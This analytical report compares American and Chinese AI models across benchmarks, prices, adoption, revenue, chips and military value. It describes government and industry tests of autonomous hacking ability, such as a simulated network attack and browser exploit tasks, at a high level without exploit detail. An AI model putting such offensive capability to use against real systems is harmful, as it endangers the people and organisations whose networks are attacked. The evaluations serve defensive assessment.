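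A price comparison is much more favorable to China. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it looked for an American model about as capable and not much more expensive per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. CAISI then compared the average cost of the tasks that both models solved, using the developers' own prices. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

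One reason for the wide range is that the two companies charge differently for different kinds of tokens.

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Repeated input, stored from an earlier request | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Suppose a model has to read a million tokens and write 100,000. If all the input is new, V4 costs $2.09 and GPT-5.4 mini $1.20. If the models have already stored the input, as often happens when an agent rereads the same files, V4 costs $0.36 and GPT-5.4 mini $0.53. V4 is 74% more expensive in the first case and 31% cheaper in the second, even though both models use the same number of tokens. In practice, one model may also need more tokens than the other.

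CAISI's method suits work for which both models are good enough and extra capability adds little value. It can't put a price on the tasks that GPT-5.5 solves and V4 doesn't. V4's low price doesn't help a company whose work consists of such tasks.

### Share of use among open models

Chinese open-weight models also lead in use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. In March 2025, American models had 177 million cumulative downloads and Chinese models had 97 million. A year later, American models had 723 million and Chinese models had 1.15 billion. On OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many models, the Chinese share of open-model tokens rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months.

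China's lead in quality was much smaller than its lead in usage. Its best open model overtook the best American one on Arena in December 2024 and has stayed ahead. Lambert and Brand explained that a small lead in performance can create a large lead in adoption, because people who use open models choose the best one by default.

The OpenRouter data fit this explanation fairly well. Meta's share of tokens fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August. MiMo-V2-Flash, which the Chinese company Xiaomi released in December, had 27% by January 2026. The data cover only the ten most used open models each month, which makes the swings look somewhat larger.

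The download figures fit less well, because about three quarters of the downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while the models competing for first place on Arena are mostly far larger. Alibaba's Qwen family, which includes many small models, accounts for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models. Qwen's success may owe more to its range of sizes than to China's lead at the top.

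Some American models are also more popular than their quality ranking would predict. Lambert and Brand divided each model's downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored about 20 after six months, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 stayed below 1. GPT-OSS 120B had weak competition because few popular models are close to its size. Users may want the best model their hardware can run rather than the best model overall.

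Downloads are also a poor measure of economic value. Automated tests download the same small model repeatedly, while a company that serves millions of customers with a model it downloaded once adds only one to the count. The figures also leave out closed models, which bring in most of the American companies' revenue.

### From revenue back to capability

A tenfold lead in revenue doesn't imply that American models are far better, as the three value functions show. A tiny lead in capability could produce the same ratio in a winner-take-most market, while even a large lead might not if value flattens as capability rises.

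Revenue responds to capability. Moonshot AI's annualized revenue more than tripled between June and August, after the release of Kimi K3. Z.ai's average price for access to its models roughly doubled between the start of the year and the end of August, while use grew more than 40-fold, according to 李's *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%*. Low prices alone can't explain that growth, and better models are a likely cause.

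Revenue can shift severalfold between companies with similar capabilities, depending on what they build around their models and whom they sell to. OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models in much the same markets, and both had models at or near the frontier from the start of 2026 to August. Over that period, OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from about $21 billion to $40 billion, and Anthropic's from about $9 billion to $65 billion. Counting OpenAI's partner sales in full would add perhaps 40% to its figures, but Anthropic would still be ahead in August.

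Between countries, several other influences make the inference weaker still:

- Market access matters because customers in some countries pay more readily for software. 36Kr describes North American companies as more willing to pay, which helps Anthropic. MiniMax earned 60.8% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026, as 卜, in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源*, reported.
- Chinese developers charge less. If a company sells at a quarter of its rival's price, a tenfold gap in revenue is only a 2.5-fold gap in use. Low prices also leave less profit. By Rhodium Group's estimates, Anthropic keeps about 65 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct costs of serving customers, compared with 26 cents for Z.ai and 18 for MiniMax.
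- Anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer, apart from any license terms. Kimi K3's license requires companies that earn more than $20 million in a year from hosting it to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot AI was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a 30% share of such revenue, so a dollar that a customer spends on Kimi K3 through one of them would add at most 30 cents to Moonshot AI's accounts.
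- A company short of chips can't serve everyone who wants to pay. After Kimi K3's release, Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers for a time to save computing capacity for existing ones. Anthropic, by contrast, bought extra capacity at high short-term prices, which was the main reason for its operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.
- Some buyers won't send their data to a supplier they distrust, however good the model is. Revenue figures can't separate this effect from the others.

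Most of these factors lower Chinese revenue relative to Chinese capability, so the level of revenue is a poor measure of the capability gap. However, a sudden change in revenue after a release is some evidence of how much customers value the new model.

### Whether diffusion or the frontier decides

Some analysts think the race to put AI to use matters more than the competition for the best model. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, concluded that diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, will very likely determine who benefits most. It drew a comparison with the Cold War, whose outcome it said depended on turning inventions into productive industries as well as on being first into space.

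A country with weaker models could gain more from AI if more of its firms use them. Suppose country A's models can do five kinds of office work, but only 20% of its firms use them. Country B's models can do three kinds, and 50% of its firms use them. If each kind of work brings the same gain to each firm that uses the models, A gets 5 × 20 = 100 units per hundred firms and B gets 3 × 50 = 150. To catch up, A could raise adoption to 30%, or stay at 20% and develop models that can do eight kinds of work.

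Firms can't adopt an ability that no model has. Z.ai has described a model's commercial value as the ceiling of its intelligence multiplied by the number of tokens that customers use. Under this formula, more use can make up for a lower ceiling, but only on work that the weaker model can do. If the most valuable uses, such as scientific research, need abilities that only the leader has, a follower gains nothing from higher adoption in those uses.

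Much of this disagreement is about how quickly firms adopt new abilities compared with how quickly the follower catches up. Suppose the follower matches each new ability after seven months. If the leader's firms adopt it at a steady pace over five years, only 12% of them will be using it before the follower's firms can start, but if adoption takes six months, all of them will be.

Xiaomi's and Moonshot AI's rapid gains show that programmers and software companies can switch models within weeks. But replacing one model with another is much easier than reorganizing a hospital or a factory around AI for the first time.

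It is also unclear which country is ahead in diffusion. Recorded Future found that China had filed more patents for uses of generative AI in many industries, but a patent doesn't show that firms have adopted the invention. Firms also don't have to use their own country's models. If Microsoft, Amazon and Google offer Kimi K3 to their customers, American firms can benefit from Chinese progress while Moonshot AI collects a share of the revenue.

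## Military and security value

Revenue is a poor guide to what an AI model is worth to an army or an intelligence agency, since neither sells its results. A lead in capability can help them in three ways. The leader's model may cross a threshold and do a task that was impossible before. It may win a contest against an opponent who is also improving. Or the leader may be able to run more copies of a model at once.

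### One lag in three situations

Suppose a follower always stays seven months behind the leader.

Suppose, for example, that the leader's model becomes good enough in January to translate intercepted radio traffic without a human translator, and the follower's model reaches the same threshold in August. The leader has an advantage on this task for seven months, then loses it however much its model improves afterwards. By August the leader will probably have crossed other thresholds, so a constant lag gives it a series of temporary monopolies.

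Suppose two sides use AI to steer drones that fight each other, and each side's Elo rating rises by 240 points a year. A seven-month lag equals a gap of 140 points, so the leader wins 69% of the duels this year and every year after. If both sides improve twice as fast, the same lag equals 280 points and the leader wins 83%.

As an example of a lead in quantity, suppose both sides use a model to search satellite images, and the leader has enough chips to run 14,000 copies while the follower has enough for 1,000. The follower gets an equally good model seven months later, but it still can't run more than 1,000 copies unless it obtains more chips or learns to run the model on fewer.

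| | January | August | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold: who can translate the traffic | Leader only | Both | Both |
| Contest: duels that the leader wins | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Quantity: copies of the January model, leader and follower | 14,000 and 0 | 14,000 and 1,000 | 14,000 and 1,000 |

### Kimi K3's results in hacking tests

The best public evidence is about cybersecurity, which two governments test regularly. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their joint results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.

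One test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores models by how far they get toward a working attack. The other was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|
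| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks with the most severe outcome, full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress in the network attack | 17 of 32 steps | 28.5 of 32 steps |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 attempts |

The top three rows support the view that Kimi K3 was far behind. On ExploitBench it scored much closer to GLM-5.2 (24%), the best open-weight model of the previous month, than to the American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks, so refusals don't explain the low scores.

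Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once without human help, as the last row shows, which supports the view that it had crossed a threshold. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the same simulation, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 came out in April, 12 weeks before Kimi K3, so Kimi K3 was about 12 weeks behind it if the measure is whether a model can complete the attack at all.

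The same row also shows a large gap in reliability, though ten attempts measure it poorly. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from 0.3% to 45%. How much reliability matters depends on the consequences of failure. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 65% of the time needs three for a 90% chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds 10% of the time needs 22, which may be more than an intruder can make without being detected.

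Full control of the target is also a threshold, and Kimi K3 did not reach it on any of the 41 tasks. Whether Kimi K3 had "crossed the threshold" in July depends on whether the target is a small company's network or a modern browser.

The AI security company Irregular found a similar pattern in its own tests. Its report, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, describes Kimi K3 as the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly evaluated model had solved one at the end of 2025, and the best closed models began to do so in early 2026. On Irregular's hardest tests, which involve open-ended research on real software, Kimi K3 made progress but solved none. Irregular concluded that Kimi K3 lacked reliability over long tasks more than it lacked basic knowledge of security.

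The two institutes called their results preliminary because they used few benchmarks and could run only some tests, given how Kimi K3 was hosted. The simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, didn't penalize a model for setting off alarms, and was deliberately built with a route to the target. The completed attack is therefore weak evidence of how a model would perform against a well-defended network. The evaluators also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The table therefore compares what the models can do, and an ordinary customer of an American company gets less than those scores suggest.

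The Decoder suggested why Kimi K3 might have trailed by more here than on general tests. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced attacks, so those outputs would contain plenty of programming but little hacking. This explanation fits the scores but holds only if the accusation is true. Moonshot AI may also have put less effort into hacking.

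### The cyber lag in months

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The open-weight models in UK AISI's published results are Chinese and the closed ones American, so the lag is also some evidence of the gap between the two countries.

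The range comes from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks that each require a specific skill, and the other is the 32-step network attack.

| Open-weight model | Lag on short tasks | Lag on the network attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 months, level with Claude Opus 4.6 | Just under 7 months, level with Claude Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 5 months, level with Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 7 months, below Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

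Both models were further behind on the long task. V4 Pro's lag there may fall outside the published range, because Sonnet 4.5 was seven months old and was not the best closed model in cybersecurity when it came out. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark linked the difference to a common view that open models can look strong on the surface but generalize less well. UK AISI was more cautious, because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and a model that gets stuck may lack either the hacking skill for one step or the ability to follow a long plan. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

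The shorter lag doesn't show that the score gap has narrowed. GLM-5.2 matched a model from February on the short tasks, but the closed frontier jumped in April. According to Digital Watch, GPT-5.4, released in March, succeeded on 52% of UK AISI's expert-level tasks, and GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71% seven weeks later. A backward-looking lag doesn't reflect such a jump until the follower approaches the new level. The forward-looking lag could be longer, and UK AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump.

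Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, found that the model had a strong ability to build complete attacks on its own. It described Claude Mythos Preview, launched in April, as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks of this kind. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for tighter export controls, but *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from Epoch AI, also found that GLM-5.3 could carry out a practical attack. It reported that the model compromised six recent versions of the Firefox browser, and put the computing cost of such an attack at $1,000.

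However, GLM-5.3 was further behind on an average of many tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed it where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier. Counted back from August, that is January or February, before Mythos Preview launched. The two findings are compatible, because a model can cross the same threshold as a stronger one without matching its average score. The longer lag doesn't show that open models have fallen further behind since June, because Epoch AI and UK AISI use different tests.

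Developers can also lower their own models' scores on purpose. In October, Moonshot AI reduced the hacking ability of its new Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A hacking test of that model would show a longer lag, even though Moonshot AI could have released a more capable version. The released version is what matters to a government worried about criminals, but one worried about the Chinese state also has to consider what Moonshot AI could build without the restriction.

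### Time for defenders to prepare

UK AISI treats the lag as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get an open one of similar ability. Anthropic used the lag this way in April, when it gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders before any wider release. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

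How long a lag defenders need depends on how quickly they can act. Suppose they need five months to find and repair the flaws that a new model can exploit. With a seven-month lag, they finish two months before attackers catch up, but a four-month lag gives attackers a month in which the flaws are still open. Shortening repairs by three months would help defenders as much as lengthening the lag by three months.

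Attack and defense are also a contest, because each side responds to the other. A wave of serious vulnerabilities became public in October 2026, and security teams were under strain. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *The ATOM Report*, suggested that this might be a sign of the system working, since more people and money were going into repairs. A rising number of disclosed flaws can therefore mean either that attackers are gaining or that defenders are finding the flaws first.

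### Copies and chips

Quantity depends mainly on chips, and data centers can differ widely in capacity. Huawei's site at Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to calculate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that about 113,000 Huawei chips were in operation, equivalent in computing power to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

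The 90% interval for Horinger's capacity runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so even if Colossus 2's capacity is known exactly, it could be from 8 to about 30 times Horinger's.

Suppose one copy of a large model takes up 40 H100-equivalents. Horinger could run about 2,000 copies and Colossus 2 about 28,000, or 14 times as many. Each copy can serve many users at once, but this raises both sites' capacity without changing the ratio. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Colossus 2 would still be eight times as large even if it didn't grow.

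A comparison of two sites is only a rough guide to the two countries, and other comparisons give different ratios.

| Comparison | American advantage |
|---|---|
| Computing capacity that has ended up in each country since 2022 | 7 times |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 times |
| Output of Nvidia and Huawei in 2026 | 25 times |

The ratio of 7 comes from Epoch AI, which estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. The ratio of 25 comes from *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). China has more computing capacity than Huawei's output alone would suggest, partly because it has also obtained foreign chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's capacity through 2025. The ratio of 7 is the most relevant to how many copies China can run today. The ratio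 of 25 is more relevant to a future in which China has to rely on its own chips.

That ratio could become much larger. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of it as Huawei in 2028 and to get 9 times as much computation from each gigabyte. Together, these would give Nvidia about 100 times as much computation as Huawei. Chinese models could stay the same number of months behind while China's disadvantage in the number of copies it can run quadrupled.

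Running more copies of a model can make up for low reliability, as can repeated attempts, but China has both worse models and fewer chips, so the two disadvantages add up. Extra copies are also of little use once a military has enough. If an agency needs 1,000 copies to search all its satellite images, Horinger is already large enough to run them.

For a buyer with a fixed budget, the comparison can favor China. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much per task as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 2.5 times as much as GLM-5.2. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, which may not reflect the actual cost of computing. A small group with little money could make many more attempts with a Chinese model, even though China has far fewer chips.

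### Whether better models are what armies lack

Some defense analysts doubt that model capability is the main limit on military use of AI. Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, lists eight bottlenecks in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), using autonomous drones as the main example. GovAI's summary of the paper describes the barriers as organizational, technical and operational, and suggests that the American military edge may depend on how fast the country builds and adopts new technology. AI already has a growing role in intelligence analysis and decision support, but Steckler expects more difficulty with physical systems.

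Slow adoption can cancel a lead in models, as it can for firms. Suppose the leader has a suitable model seven months before the follower, but needs 36 months to put it into service, while the follower needs 24. The follower's forces will be using their model five months before the leader's forces are using theirs.

Chinese forces also face limits in using AI. A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning. But their energy use and slow responses had prevented wide deployment, according to the Chinese summary in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Command culture may also limit their use. The Chinese military's own newspaper has insisted for years that AI can't replace commanders, although Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing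 That*, doubts that this promise will hold.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that tests of a model alone understate the risk from AI hacking, because what a model can do also depends on its tools, the software that directs it and its freedom to act. Booz Allen is a defense contractor that sells cybersecurity services, so it benefits when the threat looks large. But if the argument is right, a country with a slightly weaker model and better tools could be ahead in practice.

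Sebastian Elbaum takes the opposite view in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026). Publicly released frontier models underpin the Pentagon's systems, so an adversary can copy much of the advantage by training on the models' outputs, without breaking into a military network. This assumes that the model is an important part of the advantage, and there is some evidence that it is. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report that US Central Command used Claude during Operation Epic Fury through a Palantir software platform.

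Much of the disagreement arises because each side has a different kind of system in mind. A military that already has a platform such as Palantir's may be able to swap models quickly, in which case a lead of a few months can affect operations. A new drone also needs factories, trained crews and spare parts, which can take years, so a seven-month lead in models is short by comparison.

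## Why analysts reach opposite conclusions from the same models

People who disagree about the AI lead may believe different things about the models, or they may only be using different measures. We can tell which by writing down the actors, models, scale, kind of distance and dates behind each claim, then asking whether the two sides would still disagree if they used the same ones.

### "Effectively closed" against eight months

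In April 2026, Stanford HAI called the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed". On May 1, CAISI put it at about eight months.

| | Stanford HAI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | United States and China | United States and China |
| Models | Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the trend of the best released American models |
| Scale | Arena ratings, from human votes | Combined score on 16 benchmarks |
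| Kind of distance | Percentage of a rating | Months |
| Date | March 2026 | April 2026 |

The actors are the same and the dates are close, so neither explains much of the disagreement. The kind of distance measured explains more, and converting Stanford HAI's figures into months removes that difference. The best American rating on Arena rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the American lead of 39 points equals about five months. This is a rough figure because the top rating rises in steps, but it is much closer to eight months than "closed" is.

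The choice of Chinese model could explain the rest, since Kimi K2.6 was more than three months closer to the American frontier than V4 Pro on Epoch AI's index. Even if Stanford HAI and CAISI used the same models and reported the gap in months, they might still disagree about whether votes or test results better reflect a model's ability. Neither result is a reason to doubt the other's data.

### The reception of Kimi K3

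After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, Axios announced that China had "erased" America's AI lead. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the model remained behind, citing the hacking tests by UK AISI and CAISI. In September, Chan and Castillo's Associated Press article *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), carried by ABC News, reported that China was closing the gap.

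| | Axios | Lutnick | Associated Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | United States and China | United States and China | United States and China |
| Models | Kimi K3, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 and the American models best at hacking | Several recent models from each country |
| Scale | Arena rankings, with price | Two hacking tests | Artificial Analysis' ranking and Stanford HAI's report |
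| Kind of distance | Rank | Score gap | Rank, and a general trend |
| Dates | July 2026 | July 2026 | Recent years, and July to September 2026 |

Axios and Lutnick could accept each other's evidence without contradicting themselves. Kimi K3 ranked first on Arena for building the visible part of websites, but it scored 32% on a hacking test where the strongest American models scored 76%.

General measures are better for judging whether the lead had been erased, and they support Lutnick. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' index and Fable 5 scored 60. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 was four to five months behind. But Axios also wrote that Kimi K3 had caught up with models that defined the American frontier "just weeks ago". That claim about time lag fits the Artificial Analysis index, on which the lag was about six weeks.

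Moonshot AI wrote on its website that Kimi K3's overall performance "still trails" that of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to CyberScoop. But Fortune (2026) reported that the company claimed to have "substantially outperformed" GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot AI's published results support the more modest claim, since Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on only 19 of 35 benchmarks. Alibaba similarly said three days later that its own new model trailed only Fable 5.

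In their Associated Press article, Chan and Castillo described China as catching up over several years, but they also reported that Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis' ranking in about two months, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI all released stronger models. Rank is a poor measure of the gap between countries because it depends on how many models each country releases. Kimi K3 would fall four places if four American companies each released a slightly better model, even though the gap between the two countries' best models may barely change.

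Analysts using the same general index in July would have agreed that Kimi K3 was behind by fewer months than earlier Chinese models, but they could still have disagreed about whether China had sped up. thezvi argued that it had not, because Kimi K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models. The official score was almost 2 points higher, which would put Kimi K3 slightly above that line. That difference is within the margin of error, so one model isn't enough to show whether China sped up.

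### From "nanoseconds" to 18 months

Tuquero (2026) collected estimates from officials, executives and researchers in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

| Speaker | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, White House adviser | June 2025 | China is three to six months behind |
| Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia | September 2025 | China is "nanoseconds" behind |
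| Donald Trump, US president | January 2026 | The United States leads "by a lot" |
| Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | January 2026 | Chinese models are six months behind |
| Matt Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment | January 2026 | China matches the best new American model after roughly six to 18 months |

All the speakers compare the United States and China. As quoted, none of them named a test or a particular pair of models, so we can compare only the dates and the kind of gap they meant. Sheehan estimated how long Chinese models will take to reach the current American level, while Hassabis probably meant how long ago American models were at the current Chinese level. The first period is longer if Chinese models improve more slowly than American ones, so both men could be right.

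Trump and Hassabis could also have been describing the same gap. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a lead of only six months means the leader's model can handle tasks 2.8 times as long as the follower's. Trump's phrase is even easier to defend if it refers to chips. Tuquero rated the statement "half true", because experts put the lead in models at only a few months but the United States had a commanding lead in chips.

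Huang's remark is harder to reconcile with the others. If he meant models, it conflicts with every measured average. The shortest lag Epoch AI found between 2023 and December 2025 was four months. But he spoke of China, not its models, and may have meant its whole technology industry. "Nanoseconds" is also plainly a figure of speech. Agreeing on a measure would probably bring the other estimates within a few months of each other, but Huang's can't be tested until it is clear what he was referring to.

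### Whether developers trained on public benchmarks

Even if analysts used the same measure, they would still disagree about some facts, such as whether Chinese developers trained their models on public benchmark questions or close copies of them.

The best evidence that they did is still that DeepSeek V4 Pro trails by much more on CAISI's private programming test than on a public one, though the two tests cover different kinds of programming.

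Kimi K3, by contrast, came close to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a private set of office tasks, but fell far behind American models on ExploitBench, a public hacking test. If training on public questions were the main reason for its high scores, we would expect the reverse. Here too, the tests measure different skills, so the comparison doesn't rule out such training.

Independent testing gives only partial reassurance. The Decoder found that Artificial Analysis' results for Kimi K3 largely agreed with Moonshot AI's claims, which suggests that the company reported its scores honestly. But a model that had seen the questions in training would score well in independent tests too.

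A developer can also tune a model for benchmarks without using any test questions. thezvi argued that companies can focus on the skills that benchmarks reward and neglect the rest, and judged that Kimi K3's scores modestly overstate its practical ability. Varied tasks written after the model's release would be better evidence of that ability than rerunning the old benchmarks.

### How much Chinese models owe to distillation

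Anthropic has accused Moonshot AI and other Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Axios reported that the alleged campaigns involved millions of exchanges. That number would measure how hard the developers tried, but not how much their models improved.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation. In a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry argued that the charge ignores how soon Chinese models come out after American ones. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but named none.

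The timing can seem to support either side. Fable 5 had been available for only 37 days when Kimi K3 came out, too short a time for its outputs to have shaped most of the training of such a large model. But 37 days may be enough to affect the last stages, and Moonshot AI could have used older Claude models for much longer.

Researchers outside government have also disagreed. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several pointed to a lack of evidence for the accusation, and that some emphasized the model's technical innovations. thezvi thought distillation was clearly part of the explanation for Kimi K3, but far from all of it, and attributed many of the gains to the model's size. With 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 was the largest open model at its release. Moonshot AI says the model's new designs and training methods use computation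 about 2.5 times as efficiently as those of its predecessor, Kimi K2. If a leading developer's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed, that improvement is worth about four months of progress.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by thezvi, informally estimated that the quality of Kimi K3's pretraining was about eight months behind the frontier. The finished model is about five months behind on Epoch AI's index. If both figures are right, Moonshot AI's work after pretraining gained it about three months relative to American developers, and distillation at that stage can explain at most those three months. Distillation could also have contributed earlier, if Moonshot AI used American models' outputs in pretraining.

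Better evidence probably exists in private, since Anthropic can see which accounts sent which requests and Moonshot AI knows what it trained on. The size of the effect will remain uncertain until one of them publishes enough for outsiders to check.

This dispute is about the cause of the present gap, not its size. Two equally good models get the same score on a programming test, even if only one of them learned to program from Claude's answers. The cause matters mainly for forecasts of how the gap will change.

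### How far ahead unreleased American models are

Public comparisons leave out models that few people can use. Fortune reported that Anthropic had based Fable 5 on Mythos 5 and had restricted Mythos 5 to a few companies. Mythos 5 is reportedly the most capable model at hacking, so the American lead over Kimi K3 was larger than a comparison of public models would show, at least in hacking.

thezvi judged Kimi K3 to be solidly behind Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, just over three months before Kimi K3's release. If that is right, the general lead is at least that long, or almost five months counting from when Anthropic's own staff got access to Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's estimated score on Epoch AI's index is higher than Kimi K3's, but the margins of error overlap.

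Later releases also show some of what companies were holding back. When Kimi K3 came out, Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building newer systems that could restore their lead, and by September new American models had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth place. But Chinese developers were preparing models too, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Comparing America's unreleased models with China's released ones would exaggerate the gap. Measuring it properly would require access to both countries' internal models, which no public evaluator has.

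### Whether private tests are fair

Keeping a test's questions private makes it harder to train models on them, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Stanford HAI describes a review of nine widely used benchmarks that found invalid questions in all of them, from 2% on one mathematics test to 42% on another. Researchers could find these errors because they could read the questions. People outside CAISI can't tell whether its private programming test has fewer errors or more.

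Faulty questions can shrink a measured lead without favoring either country. Suppose the leading model gets 80% of the valid questions right and the follower 60%, but a fifth of the test is impossible and both fail it. Their scores become 64% and 48%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. The faults favor one country only if its models are more likely to give the answers that the test wrongly counts as correct.

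Scores also depend on the software around a model, which controls how the model uses tools and how long it can work. CAISI gives every model the same software. This comes closer to testing the model alone, but the software may suit some models better than others. On several programming tests, Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi K3 instead reports results with the company's own software, Kimi Code. For rival models on one of these tests, Terminal-Bench 2.1, it uses the best score each achieved with any software. This approach comes closer than CAISI's to testing what a customer would use.

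CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, and V4 Pro trailed by a similar margin on the independent ARC-AGI-2 test. Both facts count against the suspicion that CAISI designed its tests to make Chinese models look bad. A British government institute also took part in the evaluation of Kimi K3. None of this shows that CAISI chose the right mix of subjects. Giving more weight to mathematics, where V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5, would have produced a smaller gap from the same answers.

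### Interests behind the choice of measure

thezvi accused many commentators of wanting a story in which China catches up, often because they oppose AI regulation or favor open models. People's reactions to Kimi K3 give the charge some support. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Sacks called the model's first place on Arena's front-end coding ranking "concerning" and used it to argue for a hands-off approach to regulation. A year earlier, Sacks had used China's short lag to argue that overly strict export controls might backfire.

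Others drew different lessons from the same release. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*, reported that the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy, while the AI critic Gary Marcus questioned why American companies were spending $1 trillion when Chinese ones spent so much less. They disagreed about what the result meant for policy, so the choice of measure can't explain it. thezvi also has policy views, including strong opposition to selling China more computing power, so the same charge could be made against thezvi.

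Most of the groups involved could benefit from either a small gap or a large one.

| Group | Possible benefit if the gap looks small | Possible benefit if the gap looks large |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sellers | They can argue that export controls have failed | They can argue that sales to China pose little danger |
| American developers | They can ask for lighter regulation or tighter limits on rivals | They can charge more and attract investment |
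| Chinese developers | They win customers and investors | They attract fewer accusations and sanctions |
| Government evaluators | Their work seems more urgent | Their government's policy seems to be working |
| Investors | Shares in cheaper Chinese rivals rise | Shares in leading American companies rise |

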